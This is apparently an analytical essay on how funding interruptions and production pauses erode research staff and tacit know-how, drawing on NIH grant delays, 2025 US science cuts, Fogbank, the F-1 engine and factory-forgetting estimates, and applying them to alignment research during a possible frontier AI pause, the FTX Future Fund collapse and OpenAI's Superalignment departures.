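- Tax and unemployment insurance records showed where those people later worked in the United States and what they earned.
- The 2020 census showed who was still living in the country.
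- A database of biomedical papers showed who was still publishing, wherever they lived.

Unlike the authors' addresses that researchers used to track stem-cell scientists, tax records also cover people who stop publishing.

The delays harmed only people in laboratories with a single R01. The sample included about 4,200 people in 600 of these laboratories, and 13,500 people in 1,200 laboratories with more than one R01. Laboratory heads with a second R01 could pay salaries from it until the first one resumed, and their staff's employment did not change measurably. In laboratories with only one, spending fell sharply, and most of a laboratory's spending is on salaries. The contrast also makes it more credible that the delays caused the harm. If disorganised laboratory heads tended to have both late grants and staff who left, the same pattern should have appeared in laboratories with more than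 one R01.

### Three people in a hundred

Using difference-in-differences, Tham and colleagues found that an interruption in grant funding raised the chance of not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, and that this effect lasted for at least five years. Among people in laboratories whose funding arrived on time, the share without American earnings rose by about 8 points, from 4.2% just before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later. Tham and colleagues call the effect an increase of almost 40% because they compare the additional 3 points with this 8-point rise.

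Out of 100 people in a laboratory with no delay, about 12 would therefore not be working in the United States five years later. With a delay, it would be about 15. The following table divides the extra people by where they were and whether they published:

| Extra people per 100 after a delay | Not working in the US | Not working and absent from the 2020 census | Not working and not publishing in a given year |
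|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Doctoral students and postdocs | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Other non-faculty staff | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Faculty | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The estimates for other staff are too uncertain to rely on, and even the main figure of 3 could plausibly be anywhere from just under 1 to just over 5.

About half of the extra people had apparently left the country. The census shows only that they were not living in the US in April 2020, so some may have returned since, although Tham and colleagues describe them as having left permanently. Of the extra people without American jobs, 87% were not publishing, though their abstract gives the impression that these people became 90% less likely to publish. The 87% would include a technician who had never written a paper, so it exaggerates how many active authors stopped.

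People from interrupted laboratories who worked in the United States every year earned about 20% less than their counterparts in uninterrupted ones. They were more likely to have moved to another university job but no more likely to have taken one in industry, so the delay does not seem to have pushed them into better-paid work. Faculty earnings hardly changed. Most professors had long-term university contracts, while postdocs usually had temporary ones that depended on the grant.

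Interrupted funding led some researchers to leave American universities sooner than they otherwise would have. The share working at these universities immediately fell by 5 percentage points, but the gap closed within two years as researchers with uninterrupted funding also left. A study that stopped after one year would have overestimated the lasting loss to universities.

Long delays did no more harm than short ones. Gaps of 30 to 90 days raised the share not working in the United States by 4.5 percentage points, and longer gaps raised it by only 1.1. The difference may be chance, but a short gap could do much of the damage because when the old grant ends, nobody in the laboratory knows how long the wait will be or whether NIH will renew the grant. One laboratory head told Tham and colleagues about a technician who had already taken another job by the time the money came. Another laboratory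 head had a union contract that required six months' warning to staff if funding was not secure. Universities offered some bridge funding, but usually too little to keep people. An alignment group with a single large donor could lose junior staff in the same way if the donor took three months to decide, even if the answer was yes.

### The cuts since 2025

The Trump administration began cutting research soon after it took office in January 2025. Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad* reports that in 2025 the National Science Foundation terminated about $1 billion in grants and dismissed a tenth of its staff, while NIH cancelled more than $1.8 billion in grants and lost 5% of its staff. By early 2026, more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had lost or left their jobs because of cuts to the federal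 workforce.

*Meet the researchers leaving the US because of Trump's funding cuts* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) cites a much larger figure from one tracking tool, which estimates that up to $174 billion in federal grants has been cut or frozen since the start of the president's second term. That is more than three times NIH's annual budget, so it presumably includes a lot of money for things other than research, and some of it was frozen rather than cut. A White House spokesperson told Ramakrishnan that the president was "ending waste" and funding "real science".

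Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Federal funding cuts driving Massachusetts brain drain* cites a newspaper report that, after court challenges, researchers recovered most of the federal funding frozen or cut in 2025. But when STAT, a health news site, surveyed NIH-funded researchers, only 35% of those with cut or delayed grants said their funding had been fully restored by the end of that year. Both can be true if a few large grants account for much of the recovered money, or if many laboratories recovered most but not all of their funding. More than a quarter of the researchers surveyed had laid off members of their laboratories, who would not necessarily return if a court later restored the grant.

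Congress rejected the deepest proposed cuts and gave NIH $48.7 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, but the agency then had trouble spending it. Jennifer Troyer, who left NIH at the end of 2025, told POZ, a magazine about HIV, that her division, which oversees grants for research on the human genome, had lost about two-thirds of its staff that year. Part of the problem was therefore delay, much like the delays Tham and colleagues had studied, but this time many laboratories were affected at once. A second R01 would protect a laboratory less if both grants were late, and a postdoc who lost one job would find fewer other laboratories hiring. The effect per person could easily be larger than 3 in 100, though nobody has yet repeated the analysis with tax records from these years.

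### What young scientists said they would do

The first evidence was about intentions. Three-quarters of the American researchers who answered a Nature poll in March 2025 were thinking of moving abroad. The share was only slightly higher among young scientists, whose results received a lot of attention. Of the 1,030 doctoral students and postdocs who answered, 803 (78%) were considering a move, compared with about 70% of the other respondents, as implied by the totals in Scientific American.

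A better survey took place in the same month. Pierre Azoulay, Raffaella Sadun and Daniela Scur were already studying how biomedical laboratories are managed when the cuts began, so they had a list of more than 13,000 doctoral students and postdocs to contact. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, report the answers of the 916 who replied. Each person gave their present view and also recalled their view six months earlier. Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* gives the results:

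| | Six months earlier, as recalled | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to stay in the United States | 93% | 72% |
| Likely to stay in academia | 66% | 44% |
| Satisfied or neutral about having pursued a PhD | 92% | 76% |

People who are worried now may overestimate how confident they used to be. Azoulay and colleagues could check this for the question about respondents' PhDs, because about a quarter of them had also answered it before the end of 2024. Their recollections matched their earlier answers. The question about leaving the country had no such check. Only about 7% of those contacted replied, and anxious people may have been more willing to reply.

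The paper appeared in 2026, but its survey also reflects the mood in the first weeks of the cuts, before courts and Congress had reversed some of them. Even then, nearly three-quarters of respondents expected to stay in the United States. The share expecting to stay in academia fell about as much as the share expecting to stay in the country, and many of those leaving academia would go to American companies, so a count of emigrants would miss them.

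### Applications to Europe

Applying for a grant abroad takes weeks of work, so it is a stronger sign than ticking a box. The European Research Council (ERC) funds scientists of any nationality who will work in Europe. Cursor's *More and more American researchers want to move to Europe* gives the number of applicants who were working in the United States:

| ERC grant | Career stage | Previous round | Latest round |
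|---|---|---|---|
| Starting | Early | 116 | 169 |
| Consolidator | Middle | 19 | 64 |
| Advanced | Senior | 23 | 114 |

Applications to the European Research Council (ERC) from the US rose by 120% in total, from 158 to 347, while applications from everywhere rose by 17%, according to Briefly's *US grant applicants surge at prestigious European research agency*. But the ERC had also begun to offer up to €2 million extra to researchers who moved from outside Europe and needed to set up a laboratory, which would have attracted some applicants even without the changes in US policy.

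The largest increase was among senior scientists, the group that was almost unaffected in the delayed-grant study. The two results would fit together if junior researchers leave mainly because their jobs end, while senior ones leave when they get a good enough offer. Kieron Flanagan, a science-policy researcher at the University of Manchester, suspects that many of the senior applicants were born or trained in Europe. The ERC does not routinely publish nationalities, but its announcement of the 2026 Starting Grants describes several of the winners from outside Europe as European researchers who would now move back (ERC (2026)).

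Only 29 of the American-based applicants won grants in two competitions. Nine won Advanced Grants that June, according to Times Higher Education's *Sharp rise in ERC advanced grant applications from outside Europe* (2026), and 20 won Starting Grants in September, according to its *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls* (2026). Winners do not have to use the relocation money. The Brussels Times' *EU awards €838m in research grants as demand rises* (2026) reports that only seven of the 13 Advanced Grant winners from outside Europe did.

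For its next round of Starting Grants, the ERC had received 7,710 applications by the October 2026 deadline, 60% more than a year earlier. It expects to fund about one in 20 (The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026)), down from about one in 11 in the previous round. It is not yet clear how many of the new applicants work in the United States.

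### New physicists who left

The best evidence of actual moves comes from physics. Every winter the American Institute of Physics asks people who earned a PhD in the previous academic year where they are living, and asks the advisers of those who do not reply. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that the share of non-citizens living abroad rose from about 16% of 2023–24 graduates to about 29% of 2024–25 graduates, the largest one-year rise in three decades of data. Among citizens, the share rose from about 5% of 2022–23 graduates to almost 12% of 2024–25 graduates.

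The share of new physicists who left rose by 13 percentage points in one year among non-citizens and by seven points in two years among US citizens. The overall share was probably higher than the 14% who left during the job shortage of 1970. The share among non-citizens has always varied a good deal from year to year, so part of its rise may be temporary. The rise among citizens is in some ways more striking, because their share had been stable for most of the period.

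These figures cover people choosing a first job after the PhD, so they can't show how many established researchers left. A new physicist who takes a two-year postdoc in Germany may also come back. Some of the others would have left later anyway. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Gross, 2025) found that about a quarter of scientists trained in the United States go abroad over the long run. It also found that America keeps much of the benefit of their work. US patent holders account for 70% of patent citations to the research of American-trained scientists who stay, and 50% for those who leave.

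For other fields, the evidence is mainly reports from laboratory heads. Of the 367 NIH grantees in Massachusetts who answered a Boston Globe survey, more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad since January 2025, and a third had laid people off (Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia*). A laboratory counts even if it lost only one person, so these shares don't show how many people left. Ramakrishnan cites a business coalition's finding that more than half of American states had lost scientists to foreign recruitment programmes, which has the same limitation because one departure is enough for a state to count. She writes that there is no way to measure the overall change.

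### Money or visas?

The government tightened visa and immigration policy while it cut funding, and the physics survey had no question about why people had left. Mulvey writes that both changes "certainly" influenced the rise among non-citizens. That is likely, but the survey does not show how much each contributed.

Comparing citizens with non-citizens helps a little to separate the effect of immigration policy from other causes. American physicists do not need a visa to work at home, so visa rules are unlikely to explain most of the rise from 5% to 12% among them. Funding, the job market and dislike of the political climate are more likely reasons. Immigration policy could then explain why the rise was larger among non-citizens. Similarly, the share of young biomedical scientists who expected to stay fell by 15.8% among citizens and 30.8% among non-citizens.

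Foreigners may react more strongly than Americans to a loss of funding even if visa policy stays the same, which weakens this comparison. Someone from Canada or India often has family, contacts and the right to work in another country. In the delayed-grant study, which covered years before these visa changes, the chance of leaving the country rose by an estimated 2.8 points for foreign-born staff and 1.1 for US-born staff. The foreign-born estimate was too imprecise to establish a difference between the groups, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole gap in 2025 to visas.

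STAT asked laboratory heads separately about the effects of funding changes and immigration policy. According to a summary by ITIF, a Washington think tank, 13% of about 1,000 NIH-funded researchers said their laboratories had lost people to other countries because of changes in NIH funding. In response to another question, 14% said they knew of people who had turned down offers from NIH-supported laboratories because of immigration policy. Restoring the grants would do little to attract people who stayed away for that reason.

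Individual researchers often have more than one reason to leave. Halley Froehlich, who studies seafood and climate change, moved to Helsinki after her colleagues' grants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, started to stall, but she told Ramakrishnan that she had been worried about gun violence and school safety before then. James Letts and Maria Maldonado, married biologists from Canada and Argentina, left the University of California, Davis, for Australia after they had to lay off a staff scientist while waiting for delayed funding.

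### How many places there were abroad

Foreign governments advertised heavily for American scientists. Canada is spending more than $1 billion to attract foreign researchers and bring Canadians home, and the European Union has committed hundreds of millions to similar programmes. The numbers of people involved are small:

| | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers in the United States, 2022 | about 2 million |
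| Holders of science and technology doctorates who lost or left federal jobs by early 2026 | more than 10,000 |
| Researchers the EU's Choose Europe for Science pilot will fund, from any country | hundreds |
| Recruits from US institutions in the first round of Choose France for Science | 41 |
| US-based winners of ERC Starting and Advanced Grants, 2026 | 29 |

The French figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from a company blog post, Granted AI's *Europe Is Spending €900 Million to Recruit American Scientists*. Even if it is too low by half, the French and ERC schemes together recruited about one person for every hundred doctorate holders who left federal jobs. More people will have moved abroad through ordinary job openings than through these schemes, as the physics figures suggest, but there could not have been enough openings for most of the people who lost their posts.

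The schemes did not mainly help those people either. Froehlich, Letts and Maldonado all had university posts when they left. Froehlich's Finnish funding, about $3 million over five years, is the kind of offer that goes to scientists with strong records and rarely to laid-off technicians or unlucky postdocs. Kenneth Long, a particle physicist and former MIT postdoc, did get a permanent post through a French scheme, but he had already spent much of his career at CERN. Ramakrishnan reports that many scientists are staying, looking for other funding or moving to industry. Nobody has yet published a count of how many did each.

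The cuts have also reduced the number of people entering research. Major American research universities accepted 15% fewer applicants for doctoral programmes starting in autumn 2026 than a year before, and about two-thirds of the laboratory heads in both the STAT and Boston Globe surveys had advised students to consider careers outside academia. After 1970, fewer students chose physics because they saw that there were no jobs. This time universities are also admitting fewer students, so the number of new PhDs could fall in the early 2030s even if young people are just as interested in science.

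## Skills lost when production stopped

The evidence so far is mostly counts of people, but an organisation can also lose the ability to do something and not notice until it tries again. Decades after production ended, American makers of nuclear warheads and rocket engines found that the surviving records left out information they needed. Economists have estimated how fast factories lose know-how, but their estimates differ enormously, and nobody seems to have made one for alignment research.

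### Knowledge that designers could not write down

The best-known argument about this kind of loss is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995). They contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents, according to a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*. Some tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down. People mostly pick it up by working next to someone who has it, or by trial and error, as when learning to ride a bicycle.

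MacKenzie and Spinardi think weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, and making them again would be partly like inventing them for the first time.

Their main evidence is a series of interviews with current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories, which MacKenzie sets out in full in *Knowing Machines*. The designers used very large computer programs but said the programs left out important physics, so somebody had to judge when to trust the results. New designers learned this judgement by working with senior ones, who also reviewed their proposals. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook and given up. The interviewees estimated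 that the country had only 50 to 70 fully experienced designers in the late 1980s.

The laboratories had already been through one pause, a voluntary three-year halt to US nuclear testing that began in 1958. Designers came to rely more on their computer codes, and towards the end some senior people left. The younger designers had seen fewer predictions fail. One interviewee remembered that people began "to believe the codes are absolutely true". After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

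These are memories from about 30 years later, from people with a stake in the subject. MacKenzie points out that weapons designers had used similar arguments to resist a permanent test ban. But the underestimate was a real error, and it suggests a danger that a survey of jobs would not show. The designers who stayed could still do the calculations, but they had become worse at knowing when the results were wrong. In a frontier pause, alignment researchers could keep improving their methods on existing models and become too confident that the methods would work on stronger ones.

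### Doing it a second time

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept the objection that rediscovery is easier than discovery. People who know that something is possible will not give up when their first attempts fail, and they also know which approaches worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that some of the relevant skills survive in neighbouring industries, and that a later programme could aim for something simpler than the original one did. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, along with changes to its materials, institutions and political meaning.

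Experts can badly misjudge the practical part of a task, as they did in the first atomic bomb project. Robert Oppenheimer, who would run the Los Alamos laboratory, thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

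Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American bomb from a spy, Klaus Fuchs, and knew that the bomb had worked. They still had to repeat most of the calculations and experiments, and they took four years to build a bomb after receiving the description, slightly longer than the original American project. The Soviet project's leader first asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. Britain and France each took about five years to build their first bombs.

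The later countries had less money and had to build whole industries first, so these times are not a clean test of whether rediscovery is easier. Still, as far as anyone knows, every later country's first test succeeded, and among the well-documented programmes only Britain's had much personal contact with people who had already built a weapon. Skills of this kind can therefore be rebuilt without the original experts, but it takes years. A government that wants a weapon eventually might accept that delay, but it would be a serious problem if frontier AI development resumed on a fixed date and alignment researchers needed their skills immediately.

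### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, decided in the early 1990s to stop, and dismantled the production plant, leaving only a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make Fogbank had retired or left.

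NNSA recognised the danger from the start and had a sensible plan. It would build the new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and look into a substitute material. It then failed to carry out most of this:

- The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, so staff had half the planned time to relearn the process.
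- Work at the pilot plant stopped when NNSA moved the money to more urgent programmes. It resumed in 2004, but NNSA did less than it had planned.
- NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000 because it had made Fogbank before and was confident that it could do so again. Computer models could not yet show that the substitute would work as well, and the Navy preferred the proven material.

In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not fix them in time, and the first warhead was finished a year late, in September 2008.

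TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a Los Alamos journal article that explains the cause. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant to modern standards, and the result was purer than the original material. But the original had worked because of an impurity, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back.

Keeping the original staff might not have let NNSA explain this sooner. They may not have known that the impurity mattered, because they didn't need to understand why the process worked as long as it did. But if production had never stopped, they would have kept making the material the old way, with the impurity. Some of the lost knowledge was therefore in the plant and its routines, and interviews with staff about to retire might not have captured it.

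The delay cost $69 million, about 2% of what NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost. Only $22 million of this went on solving the production problems. Another $23 million went on developing the substitute after all, and $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby. The standby spending included maintaining the skills of the technicians waiting to assemble the warheads, which nobody had paid to do for the Fogbank staff during the 1990s.

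NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a list of questions and answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it "did not lose the recipe" and had faced the normal difficulties of building a complex new plant, though it conceded that retirements had made this harder. The agency had good reason to reassure the Navy and Congress, and whatever recipe it had kept did not at first produce usable material, so GAO's version seems closer to the truth.

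Critics of the weapons programme emphasised poor management. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thought bad planning had caused at least as much of the trouble as the shortage of trained staff. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* complains that advocates of new warheads had used the episode to argue that refurbishing old ones could not work, when NNSA had only needed to make Fogbank a priority. The two explanations are compatible. NNSA needed time to relearn the process because the knowledge had been lost, and poor management then used up half of that time. GAO noted that the delay in opening the plant matched the delay to the warhead almost exactly.

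A restart needs its own schedule and budget. Policymakers who planned for alignment work to return to full speed on the day a pause ended would repeat the assumption NNSA made in 2000.

### Taking apart a moon rocket's engine

Five F-1 engines, each with a thrust of about 1.5 million pounds, lifted the Saturn V moon rocket off the ground. Production ended as the Apollo programme ran down, and layoffs around 1970 scattered many of the people who had worked on it. NASA kept the blueprints on microfilm, contrary to a popular story that it lost them. Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, also started a programme in the late 1960s to record how it made the engine in case anyone wanted to restart production.

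The drawings were not enough to build another F-1 engine. Lee Hutchinson explained why in a 2013 Ars Technica article about a team of mostly young engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Workers had built each F-1 largely by hand and under great time pressure, and each engine had small peculiarities that nobody had documented. The design had also evolved through repeated testing. The drawings recorded the final shape of each part, but often not which alternatives had failed or how a skilled welder had made the pieces fit.

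The Marshall engineers wanted to understand large kerosene engines because NASA was considering new boosters for its next heavy rocket. They took a stored F-1 apart and scanned the components to build a 3D computer model, which let them see how the parts fit together and how much of the engine depended on manual skill. The engine had thousands of welds, some of which would take a day each. In January 2013 the team also fired a refurbished gas generator, the small burner that drives the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps, and took measurements with modern instruments.

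Having the engine itself let people born after the last F-1 flew recover much of what the documents lacked. They also found they did not need everything that was missing. Companies that proposed an updated engine planned to use modern manufacturing and far fewer parts, so the 1960s welders' skill would mostly have been unnecessary. But NASA never built that engine. The project shows that engineers could understand an F-1 after 40 years, which is easier than producing one that is safe to fly.

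Similarly, if better tools for alignment research appear during a long pause, some of today's hard-won skills may not be worth preserving.

### What it costs to keep a team

The Ford Motor Company once tried to build a database of everything its experienced staff knew about one subassembly of a car engine, to measure how much of their knowledge it could save. The National Research Council's *Review of the Future of the U.S. Aerospace Infrastructure* (2001) reports that Ford could capture about 90% of the necessary knowledge about individual parts, 60% for assemblies of parts and only 30% for the whole system. Percentages of knowledge are hard to define, so the exact figures do not mean much. The order is plausible, though, because it is much easier to describe a bolt than to write down how a change in one part will affect ten others.

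When Lockheed moved work such as the assembly of wings for the C-130 transport plane between its companies in California and Georgia, costs rose and schedules slipped. Its partial remedy was to move key people before the hardware and have the new team work beside the old one for weeks or months. The savings at the new site more than paid for the temporary postings, but this remedy only works while the old team still exists.

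RAND estimated that it would cost about $500 million a year to keep a core of 2,000 engineers who could develop military aircraft through a gap between projects. If the team broke up during a long gap, rebuilding it would take seven years and cost $3.5 billion, the same as keeping it for seven years. On cost alone, it would make sense to keep the team through any gap shorter than seven years. For a longer gap, letting it go would be cheaper, but the country would have to wait years for a good replacement.

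The National Research Council also warned that a team a company keeps on the payroll will still lose people and skills if it lacks worthwhile work. It said a new group with new technology can sometimes overtake an old one that is set in its ways, but cautioned against counting on this.

### How fast factories forget

Economists can measure forgetting in factories because they have records of how much labour each unit took. In the simplest theory of learning, the labour needed for each aircraft falls as the total number built rises. Since that total can never fall, the labour per aircraft should not rise. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that this theory did not fit production of the L-1011, a wide-body airliner that Lockheed built from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s. Production slumped in the mid-1970s and later recovered, and the aircraft built after the slump took more labour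 than the theory predicts.

Benkard explains this with organisational forgetting, the gradual loss of an organisation's production experience. In his model, the stock of experience E in month t is:

E(t) = δE(t−1) + output

The factor δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ were 1, E would be the total number of aircraft built. Benkard estimates δ at about 0.96, so the firm loses about 4% of its experience each month and replaces some or all of that loss by building more aircraft.

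If a factory has built two aircraft a month for many years and δ is 0.96, its stock of experience settles at 50 aircraft, because the 4% it loses each month equals the two it gains. If production stops for a year, the stock falls to about 31, or 61% of its earlier level. In this model, a slowdown also causes a loss of experience. If the factory halves its output, the stock falls to about 40 after a year and eventually to 25.

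The results for the Liberty ships, the cargo vessels that American yards mass-produced in the Second World War, show how uncertain δ is. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, put it at about 0.75 a month. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the same shipbuilding programme and found much less forgetting, in the region of 5% a month. The difference grows quickly over time:

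| Estimate | Monthly δ | Experience left after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argote and colleagues, Liberty ships | 0.75 | 42% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Thompson, Liberty ships | about 0.95 | 86% | 54% | 29% |
| Benkard, airliners | about 0.96 | 88% | 61% | 38% |

The first estimate implies that a shipyard that closed for a year would have lost almost all of its experience, while the other two imply that it would have kept more than half. Thompson's result seems more believable, partly because it is close to the estimate for aircraft. Forgetting is also easy to confuse with other changes. If a yard moves its best welders to another type of ship, its productivity falls even though nobody has forgotten anything.

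If each doubling of experience cuts the labour per aircraft by 20%, a common rule of thumb for airframes, a factory that lost 39% of its stock of experience would need only about 17% more labour for its next aircraft. With only 3% of its experience left, it would need about three times as much labour as before. The effect of a year's break could therefore be minor or severe, depending on which estimate is right.

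All of these figures come from factories, where a slump usually means that workers lose their jobs or move to other tasks. The 61% is also an extrapolation, because the L-1011 line never stopped for a year and then restarted. The formula counts only finished output, so it would leave out the practice an alignment researcher gets from studying existing models during a pause. That researcher would presumably forget much less than a riveter who has been laid off.

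Benkard also found that only some of the experience gained from building one version of an aircraft carried over to the next. Similarly, some of what alignment researchers learn from one model already stops applying when the next behaves differently. A pause would prevent this loss while the models stayed the same, but researchers might have to adjust to a larger change all at once when the pause ended.

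### Which alignment skills are written down

Much of alignment research is already written down in published papers, test questions and code for examining a model's internal workings. Researchers can also store a trained model and later run an identical copy, whereas batches of a material like Fogbank always differ slightly. Some developers release the weights (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download. For closed models, outsiders depend on the company for access. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as it exists, but this does not guarantee researchers access to them.

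Other skills are probably held mostly by teams. The following division is a judgement, since nobody seems to have measured it:

| Skill | Where it is recorded | Practice during a frontier pause |
|---|---|---|
| Running a published safety test or interpretability tool | Code and papers | Continues wherever researchers have access to models |
| Telling real misbehaviour from a faulty test | Partly in papers, largely in teams | Continues on existing models |
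| Finding out why a very large training run is going wrong | Company logs and a few experienced people | Stops if the pause bans such runs |
| Judging whether a method will still work on a stronger model | Hardly anywhere | No new results to learn from |

The skills in the last two rows are most at risk, and researchers would need them first when development resumed. A short wait between models, such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days, would hardly affect these skills. By the end of a treaty that lasted decades, most of the people who had worked on a frontier training run would have retired.

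The most useful evidence comes from machine learning in general. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff reported that he tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with about 64%. For roughly 50 of the papers, he also wrote to the authors with questions. He succeeded with about 85% of the papers whose authors replied and about 4% of those whose authors did not. The sample is small, and authors who answer their email may also write clearer papers, but the gap is so large that the answers themselves probably helped, presumably by supplying details the papers had left out.

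Raff's result also suggests that shared code is very valuable, since he deliberately worked without it. But code, like the F-1 drawings, preserves the version that worked and usually not the failed attempts that taught its writers what to avoid. An AI company could find out how much it depends on such unwritten experience by asking a new team to repeat an important piece of alignment work from the records alone, then going over the attempt with the people who did the original work. No company seems to have published the results of such a trial.

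## AI safety researchers after earlier losses of funding and teams

Alignment researchers have already been through smaller shocks. In 2022 they lost one of their largest funders within days, and since 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has closed several safety teams. Most of the researchers whose next jobs are known stayed in AI safety, often at a competitor. But the known cases are mostly prominent people, and nobody seems to have tracked everyone affected by any of these events.

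### The end of the FTX Future Fund

The founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, funded the Future Fund, which was part of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and the movement's donors have supported much of alignment research. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund opened in February 2022 and planned to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly up to $1 billion. In November, FTX collapsed and the fund's staff resigned.

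Estimates of the fund's size vary. EA Forum puts its grants at about $100 million. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding* gives $132 million across 262 grants, and Longterm Wiki's *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* gives about $160 million in commitments. The figures probably differ in date and in whether they include money promised but not paid. About $30 million was for AI safety. Press reports also gave a total of more than $530 million for AI organisations, but $500 million of that had gone to Anthropic, so that total greatly exaggerates what independent researchers stood to lose.

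Some grantees never received the money they were promised. Others had received it but did not know whether they could safely spend it, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover payments it made before it failed. Several people at AI organisations said anonymously that they feared such claims. Some grantees wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors and customers, even if no one asked for it. This made the shock worse than a late NIH grant, which does not put earlier grants at risk.

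Some of the academics who lost promised grants had to abandon their PhDs, according to Longterm Wiki. The fund also paid for work in other fields, so some of these students may not have been studying alignment.

Other donors offered help quickly. Nonlinear, another effective altruist organisation, announced emergency funding on 13 November, and a job-matching service for grantees followed on 21 November. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that has since become Coefficient Giving, invited requests from people working on AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism itself in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*. It would also consider grantees who wanted to return their FTX money.

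Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the "career transition plans" of individual grantees, but does not say how many people this covered. At $50,000 each, there would have been about 15 recipients. Grants to affected organisations are listed separately, so the total help was larger. A career transition could also mean leaving alignment research, so even if we knew the number of recipients, we could not tell how many people the money kept in the field.

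Soon after the collapse, the same grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, said it would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants (those meant to protect people in the far future, including most of its AI safety grants), though it did not yet know by how much. It still expected to spend billions of dollars over the coming decades. But researchers who had lost FTX money now had to apply, along with many others, to a funder that was about to reject more applicants. Alignment researchers therefore had less protection than biomedical laboratories with a second NIH grant, because the fund's collapse also affected their other main source of money.

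There seems to be no count of how many people left alignment research as a result. Many organisations were still scrambling for money months later, according to Longterm Wiki. Open Philanthropy's applications could support a study like Ganguli's of the Soros grants, but no such study has appeared. It would also have to account for the growth in AI jobs that followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy. The boom may have kept some people in the field who would otherwise have left, and others may have taken AI jobs unrelated to safety.

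### What became of the Superalignment team

Leopold Aschenbrenner was affected by both of the field's early shocks. He was one of five people who ran the Future Fund, and he later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI announced the team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

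Even before then, Leike wrote, the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and press reports said that OpenAI had often refused the team's requests for a fraction of the promised computing power. The team's researchers were paid and allowed to work, but could not always run their experiments.

OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups, according to Silicon Republic's *Former OpenAI safety lead joins rival firm Anthropic* (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April, gave the best estimate of how many people stayed. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) and that about 16 were left by August. Some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar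 work.

Kokotajlo's count covers more than the Superalignment team, which had about 20 members in late 2023. It is one former employee's estimate, and he was critical of the company, but the names published at the time roughly agree with it. A list from May 2024 had seven safety researchers who had left in the previous six months, and Goldman named eight more that August. That makes 15, compared with the 14 implied by Kokotajlo's figures, though the two totals may not cover exactly the same people.

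| What they did next | People |
|---|---|
| Joined Anthropic | Jan Leike, John Schulman, Jonathan Uesato |
| Founded an AI company | Ilya Sutskever (Safe Superintelligence) |
| Founded a nonprofit | Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) |
| Left alignment research | Leopold Aschenbrenner (founded an investment fund) |
| Next job not given in these reports | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Ryan Lowe, Todor Markov, William Saunders, Jeffrey Wu |

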